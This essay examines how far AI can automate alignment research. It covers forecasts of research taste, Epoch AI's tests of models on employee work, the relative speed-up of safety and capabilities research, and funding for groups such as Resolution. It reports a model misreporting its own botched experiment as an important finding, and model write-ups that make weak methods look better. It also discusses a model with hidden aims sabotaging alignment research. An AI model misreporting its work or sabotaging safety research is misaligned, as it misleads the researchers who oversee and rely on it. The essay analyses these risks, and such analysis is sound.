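Africa predicted that AI would not replace much human research taste within 18 months, by about September 2027. Africa therefore suggested that funders shift from mainly paying for people who carry out experiments to supporting researchers with good taste and the infrastructure that makes the most of their time. Africa has little confidence in a further suggestion, to hire large numbers of such researchers.

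The evidence for this is mostly indirect. In three of five research programmes that Africa's team is involved in, people say they haven't yet found the right precise questions. Africa also notes that hardly anyone claims to have automated strategic judgement, even among those who expect AI to automate experiments. But Africa describes such judgement as the team's core function, and people may overestimate how hard their own work is to automate.

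Making experiments easier to run does not always make good judgement more valuable. Suppose only one of ten possible projects is worthwhile, and an expert picks it half the time while a novice picks it one time in ten. If a team can run only one project a year, the expert finds five times as many good results as the novice.

Now suppose agents can run all ten projects in a month. If a reliable score identifies the good one, the novice finds it as often as the expert. Without such a score, somebody has to recognise the good result among the ten. At the same success rates as before, the expert recognises six good results a year and the novice about one, so the expert's advantage grows from 0.4 results a year to almost five.

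Unlike the August study, much conceptual research resembles the case without a reliable score. Africa could therefore be right about the hardest parts of alignment, even though agents do well on measurable failures without expert guidance.

Africa names two developments that could overturn the forecast. Researchers might find better ways to check claims about alignment, such as a tool that quickly turns a definition into predictions that experiments can test. This would make some formalisation more like open-ended technical work, which Africa expects AI to automate sooner. Taste might also turn out to be mostly reasoning and search, in which case models could acquire it quite suddenly.

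The advice to funders has a drawback if Nanda is right that people learn taste mainly through practice. Junior researchers get much of that practice by running experiments. If the field stopped paying them to do this, it might save money now but have fewer good senior researchers in five years.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI tested whether models could do its own employees' work to the standard it expects of them, whereas most benchmarks compare models with one another or with a score. In the October round, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, research design, short research reports, interactive data tools and research on AI data centres. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without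 human help.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the grading criteria on average. When Epoch AI tested newer models in November, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Somebody choosing a research assistant by benchmark scores alone would have missed this difference.

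A model that scores 82% can't necessarily replace 82% of an employee, because it may satisfy the easier criteria and fail the harder ones (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October, for example, models suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that anybody could run. An employer would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back, and a person would have had to find the mistakes.

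One of those mistakes would be dangerous in alignment research. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A researcher who saw only the write-up might have spent weeks studying a weakness that didn't exist.

The newer models had similar problems in November. Hong found that on research tasks they reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference limits how much a model can help a novice, because a tool that can't recognise better work can't reliably tell the novice which of two drafts to keep.

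Tools have already replaced some human work at Epoch AI. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and the organisation now partly automates that step. In November, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. If the two rounds are comparable, the best average score rose by 17 points in about a month, so conclusions about today's models may soon be out of date.

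These tests don't cover alignment research, and they hold models to the standard of a competent employee, which is well below that of a top scientist. They also measure what models can do alone. An employee who corrected a model's first draft might still have finished much sooner than without AI, in which case the models would be useful to employees even if they couldn't replace them.

### The gap to the best scientists

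Wentworth thought that tools were unlikely to close most of the gap between ordinary alignment researchers and the best scientists. Whether he is right depends heavily on how large the gap is. If the best scientist is *g* times as productive as a typical researcher, and a tool makes the typical researcher *t* times as productive as before, then:

share of the gap closed = (*t* − 1) / (*g* − 1)

If the best scientist is 20 times as productive as a typical researcher, a tool that doubles the typical researcher's output closes only 5% of the gap, and even a tenfold gain closes just 47%. If the difference is only threefold, as the forecast *AI 2027* assumed for research taste within a leading AI company, doubling the typical researcher's output closes half the gap. These figures assume that the tool doesn't help the best scientist. If it doubled everyone's output, the absolute gap would double.

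Wentworth's claim was about tools. If it is extended to agents that run whole projects, it is too pessimistic about the part of alignment that deals with measurable failures. On those failures, such agents have already beaten the first ideas of experienced researchers without learning how those researchers think.

On harder problems, the evidence so far supports Wentworth's view. The models in Epoch AI's studies fell short of one successful paper and of an ordinary employee's standard. On TASTE, the best model agreed with experienced safety researchers' choices much less often than other researchers did. None of these tests includes anyone comparable to the scientists Wentworth had in mind, so they can't show how much of the gap remains, but they suggest that giving today's models to a novice would not produce such a scientist.

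### Replacement at each stage of a project

Agents can replace fairly experienced people at some stages of an alignment project, but nobody has shown that they can replace the best researchers at the stages that depend most on judgement.

| Stage | Replacement so far | Evidence from alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a problem | Untested | People chose all ten failures in the August study |
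| Make it precise | Untested | People picked the benchmarks and checked examples by hand |
| Design an experiment | Partial | Agents found good methods for failures with a score, but missed the less obvious experiments in one alignment paper |
| Build and run it | Shown for small, well-specified experiments | Agents wrote the code and trained models for 1,601 proposed methods |
| Interpret it | Partial | Agents used scores to improve their methods, but people designed the scoring |
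| Persuade others | Untested | People wrote up the August study as a whole |

**Choosing a problem** is untested. Nobody has let an agent set a research programme and compared the outcome with an expert's. TASTE tests a much smaller decision, the choice between two written proposals. Agents that work only from benchmarks can't discover problems the benchmarks leave out. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they seemed too minor in weaker models to be worth measuring.

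**Making a problem precise** includes some routine work that software could take over. For the August study, Chen and colleagues accepted a benchmark only if the untrained model scored between 5% and 90% on it and it had at least 25 examples to grade. A program can apply those rules, but it can't use them to decide whether the examples capture what people mean by deception. Africa expects that, for now, AI will be only a sparring partner for that kind of decision.

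**Designing an experiment** is easiest to automate when a bad design wastes little time. The August agents could try hundreds of methods because each attempt was quick. Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only when a model works for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. Agents would then get far fewer attempts, so choosing a good experiment at the start would matter more.

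Senior researchers already tend to give the work of building and running experiments to junior colleagues, so agents that do it well may save juniors more time than they save the people who are hardest to replace. A senior researcher who used to review one junior's results each week might now receive ten sets of results from agents, and would need to spend more time checking them.

**Interpreting results** is partly automated only because people decided beforehand what the scores would mean. If a method improves a model's score on a good sycophancy benchmark, an agent can reasonably keep the method. If the agent has to work out whether the model became more truthful or just more argumentative, it could make the same kind of mistake GPT-6 Astra made with its pilot experiment.

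**Persuading others** takes more than good writing. The August agents wrote short papers that let people follow what they had tried, but they didn't have to convince a sceptical colleague that the method would make a deployed model safer. In general AI research, human graders rejected both papers that agents wrote in an open-ended test, and Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves because both models' write-ups made weak methods look better than they were.

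## Whether safety research speeds up as much as capabilities research

Tools that make alignment research several times faster could still leave the field no better prepared for the next generation of AI, because most of them also speed up capabilities research, the work of making AI systems able to do more. The important measure is therefore the relative speed-up, which is the speed-up in safety research divided by the speed-up in capabilities research.

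### Why relative speed matters

Suppose that at today's pace a dangerous kind of AI system is 24 months away. If a tool doubles the pace of both kinds of research, the system arrives in 12 months. Safety researchers do 24 months' worth of work in that time, exactly as much as they would have done without the tool. In general:

safety work done by arrival = months away at the old pace × (safety speed-up / capabilities speed-up)

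| Safety speed-up | Capabilities speed-up | Months until arrival | Safety work done, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 24 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 48 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.4 | 12 |

In the last row, safety research goes five times faster but gets only half as much done as it would have without the tools.

Even if safety and capabilities research speed up equally, this does some harm, because some things take a fixed amount of time. In the first row of the table, a parliament that needs 18 months to pass a law would finish before the system arrived, but in the second row it would not. Training new researchers presents the same problem, since Perez estimates that most people need 6 to 18 months to get good at running alignment experiments.

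Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, AI helps build more capable AI. In the other, AI that is still safe to use helps people make the next, more capable systems safe. The second loop has to outpace the first or restrain it, for example by giving developers better evidence of when to stop.

Restraint may be most valuable during what Carlsmith calls a "sweet spot", when AI can already help a great deal with safety but can't yet overpower humanity. A six-month pause yields six months of safety work without AI help, but the equivalent of 24 months if AI has made safety research four times faster. Carlsmith is unsure that there will be a sweet spot, or that it will last long enough to matter. Carlsmith also points out that a developer who races towards it while promising to slow down at the last moment deserves some suspicion.

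### Reasons capabilities research may gain more

Capabilities researchers can usually score their results with a test, but much alignment work has no such test. With programming tests, for example, an agent can try hundreds of changes to a training method and keep the ones that most improve the model's score.

One commenter on Carlsmith's essay about automating alignment research argued that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate, in which case no amount of work on automating alignment would remove the disadvantage. Even if individual capabilities results are hard to judge, developers can eventually check their progress against revenue, and later against the world's output of chips and electricity. Alignment researchers can rely only on human judgement, which may be faulty. Capabilities researchers can also recover from a failure and try again. The commenter thought the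 people least worried about this would push ahead fastest, so society would need norms or laws to slow them down.

Carlsmith replied that this was very possible and that norms and laws would probably play an important part, but also thinks it would be foolish to give up on using AI for alignment before trying very seriously.

The commenter's point about revenue seems weaker than the one about retrying. Revenue arrives months after a research decision and depends on prices, marketing and competitors, so it is a poor guide to which experiment to run next. It can also reward the wrong behavior, since a flattering assistant may sell well. Being able to retry affects everyday work, because a team that can tolerate mistakes can let its agents work with less supervision. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites a statement by Anthropic that Claude sessions spend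 around 80% of their time waiting for a person. A session that never had to wait would finish in about a fifth of the time. A capabilities team could get much of that speedup by accepting some spoiled experiments, but a team assessing whether a system is safe to release would take a much bigger risk by doing the same.

Sabotage could widen the gap between the two speedups. A model with hidden aims would have a reason to do alignment research badly, since good research might expose it, but little reason to sabotage research that makes its successors more powerful. Companies also have a stronger commercial interest in automating capabilities research than safety research, and they have more money and computing power to spend on it than the nonprofits that do much of the safety work.

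### Reasons safety research may gain as much

Many safety experiments need little computing power. In Anthropic's August study, each attempt took about half an hour of training on one graphics processor. But capabilities researchers often have to test whether an improvement still works on a very large model.

With Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 for labour, making everyone work four times faster makes AI research about 2.15 times faster. Suppose alignment research had a higher exponent because more of it depends on thought and small experiments. With an invented figure of 0.8, the same fourfold gain would make alignment research three times faster, and researchers would do about 34 months' worth of work, instead of 24, before the system in the earlier example arrived. This advantage disappears if AI helps less with alignment thinking, which seems to be true of conceptual research today.

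Demand from other fields may lead companies to build AI skills that alignment research also needs. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay described two measurements of how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical signals, one of about 1 millisecond and one of about 10. Repeating the experiments would only confirm both numbers. The commenter attributed the discrepancy to a false assumption about what one of the experiments was measuring. A company that wants to sell AI to biologists has a reason to make it good at noticing such mistakes. Alignment researchers have to notice the same kind of mistake when they ask whether an honesty test really measures honesty. Carlsmith agreed, but thought this would help least with the alignment questions that resemble philosophy, where no experiment can settle who is right.

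Carlsmith takes some comfort in the fact that problems with judging research also slow the automation of capabilities work. This comfort is limited because mistakes may matter less outside alignment, and AI might become good at science in general only after capabilities research has already sped up a great deal, which could leave little time for alignment.

The answer also depends on the kind of alignment work. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates empirical research, conceptual research and the direct work of making a particular system more aligned, such as producing its training data. Agents that can do capabilities research should also be able to run alignment experiments. But Cotton-Barratt classes benchmark design as conceptual research, although experimenters now do it and often find it the hardest part of their work. On this view, empirical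 alignment research could keep pace with capabilities research while work on what to measure falls behind.

### A forecast of which comes first

A forecaster on an online forum informally predicted which areas of AI research will become ten times faster first. The forecaster rated five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher number meant that AI could speed up the area more easily. Three AI systems also rated the areas, and the forecaster averaged the results, giving more weight to the human ratings. The table shows the average rating for each group of five areas.

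| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labour more than by computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Routine engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by the AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Plenty of data to train on | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
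| **Weighted average** | | **5.21** | **6.45** |

The forecaster concluded that most capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does. The exception is improving the methods for a model's initial training, which scored below three of the safety areas because it needs so much computing power. Alignment theory scored lowest of the ten areas, at 4.04, mainly because theorists find it hard to tell whether they are making progress.

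The result depends heavily on two of the weights. Safety's disadvantage in feedback and its advantage in needing less computing power almost cancel out, so the gap comes mostly from the smaller factors. Doubling the weight on computing power shrinks the gap from 1.24 points to 0.14. If sabotage is left out, the gap is still about 0.9 points.

One critic thought that the ratings for task length were wrong for the AI systems that matter most. Once a model can do most tasks that take a week, testing whether a new version is better may also take a week, which would slow capabilities research. Many alignment experiments would still take minutes or hours. The critic granted that this slowdown doesn't apply to research on making models cheaper to train or run, because the model's abilities stay the same.

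The forecaster spent about a week on the model and called its conclusions very uncertain. A score also can't be converted into a date, so a gap of 1.24 points could mean that safety research lags by a few months or by several years. Under the formula above, those two lags would have very different consequences.

### Keeping tools private

The people who built tools for alignment researchers in 2022 already worried about how much the tools would speed up safety research relative to capabilities research, so they planned to keep most of them private.

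Keeping such tools secret made some sense when a small team could build something the AI companies lacked, but it makes much less sense now. Pistillo and colleagues report that by November Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. A company with agents like that gains almost nothing from a safety group's search engine or experiment runner. Secrecy would mainly hurt safety researchers at other organisations, who would have to build the same tools themselves.

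Some things may still be worth holding back. Recordings of strong researchers at work, or a training method that improves research taste, could help a company automate the part of capabilities research that its agents do worst. An alignment technique may also turn out to make models more capable. Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, plans to publish openly and quickly by default, but will first check whether each result could also advance capabilities. Judging each result separately seems better than the 2022 policy, though reviewers will sometimes misjudge who benefits.

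The worry about dual use now applies more to the general tools that everybody uses. If models still help more with programming than with conceptual alignment work, as Demski complained in 2024, each better coding agent speeds up capabilities research more than conceptual alignment research. Safety researchers wouldn't prevent this by keeping their own software secret, but they can try to make AI better at conceptual alignment work or try to get the best models before others do.

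### Early access, computing power and benchmarks

The forecaster suggested that a company could spend a month using a new model only for safety research before using it for capabilities research. If the model tripled the pace of research, safety researchers would do three months' work in that month, while capabilities research continued at its old pace. The company would lose a month to its competitors, so it would have to be very committed or legally obliged to do this. The forecaster also wanted companies to reserve a fixed share of their computing power for automated safety research. OpenAI made a promise of this kind to its Superalignment team but reportedly didn't keep it.

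Access may get worse for researchers outside the companies. Resolution expects some of the most advanced models to stay unavailable to the public for long periods. Companies might share them only with organisations that have invested heavily in security, or might not be free to decide who gets access. The security alone could be too expensive for a small nonprofit.

Computing power is easier to buy, and more money is available for it. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) described a new fund of more than £15 million for outside alignment research. By the following summer, Resolution, several of whose founders had run the fund, put it at £30 million. The charitable funder Coefficient Giving also encourages its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

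Shared benchmarks would address safety's biggest disadvantage in the forecast, the lack of clear feedback. The forecaster proposed a standard set of safety research tasks for testing automated researchers. TASTE now does this on a small scale for one part of the work, choosing between research proposals. But Chen and colleagues point out that someone has to adapt their benchmarks to each model, because the tasks get easier as models improve. And if Cotton-Barratt is right that designing benchmarks is conceptual work, producing more will take up the time of the people who are already scarcest.

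### Whether institutions are the bottleneck

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that better models won't by themselves bring enough alignment research. It argues that structural barriers are the main obstacle and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. The paper criticises what it calls the "big" version of the case for automation, which assumes that AI systems' ability limits alignment research. On that assumption, research would speed up as the danger grew. Some researchers and forecasters have concluded that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

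Resolution's timetable supports this. It launched in June and aims to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff two years later. Pistillo and colleagues report that leading AI companies expect agents to be developing their own successors without human involvement between 2027 and 2028. An organisation founded at the start of a critical period of 6 to 12 months would still be hiring when the period ended. Coefficient Giving argues for spending quickly because organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years.

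Funding has probably grown much faster than the number of researchers. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, about six times the 2024 figure. If the number of technical researchers grew by 21% a year, as McAleese estimated, it would be about 1.5 times as high in 2026 as in 2024. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and has started a programme, Project Tailwind, to find and fund founders of new organisations.

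Safety research may get even more money, but that depends on the companies whose progress safety researchers are trying to match. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that a further $40 billion a year depends on two stock-market listings. If investors lost interest in AI, capabilities research and the growth in safety funding would probably both slow down.

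The claim in the position paper's title is still too strong for conceptual research. In Kirgis and colleagues' open-ended test, graders rejected the agents' papers, and the agents left most of their budget for model fees unspent, so a better-funded institution wouldn't have improved the result. The argument is much stronger for well-specified experiments, where agents already do well.

### Resolution's bet on theory

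Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, founded Resolution with colleagues from the institute and from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Clark (2026) reported the launch in *Import AI 461* under its original name, Sequent. Irving explains in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that the founders renamed it two weeks later, after discovering that a company using formal proofs to check software had taken the name a month earlier.

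In July, Resolution received what Coefficient Giving's chief executive called the funder's biggest technical AI safety grant so far, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Under the terms in Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the nonprofit gets $108 million, plus another $52 million if it hires well enough and needs the computing power. It will spend the money on researchers, fees for AI models, and small and medium-sized experiments, but not on large training runs.

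Resolution can afford for 60 people to each use about as much AI as the median OpenAI researcher. At $600 per person per day, this would cost $9 million over 250 working days. But Resolution can't match the companies' computing power for training models, or their unreleased models.

The forum forecast ranked alignment theory as the hardest area to speed up. Resolution instead expects theory to make automation easier, because proofs can filter out bad ideas and AI has recently become much better at mathematics. The first results are encouraging but limited. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) describes how a Resolution researcher had agents translate the resolution of singularities, a theorem about simplifying complicated geometric shapes, into a form that software can check. The researcher and the agents first wrote a 112-page plan that closely followed existing literature. The agents then produced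 about 600,000 lines of formal mathematics in roughly a week, for an estimated $135,000. Resolution has since used the result to extend its theory of how neural networks learn.

That is a large task speed-up over human work, but mathematicians already knew the theorem was true, and a person chose it. Resolution says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that models can't yet do this as well as the best researchers. It does not express confidence that automation will work in time.

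Resolution's plan also puts more pressure on the supply of experienced researchers, because it wants to hire them and doesn't currently plan to train beginners who need a lot of supervision. It admits that it may worsen the shortage of people able to found other organisations, and that junior researchers may lose opportunities as a result. It hopes partner organisations will train them.
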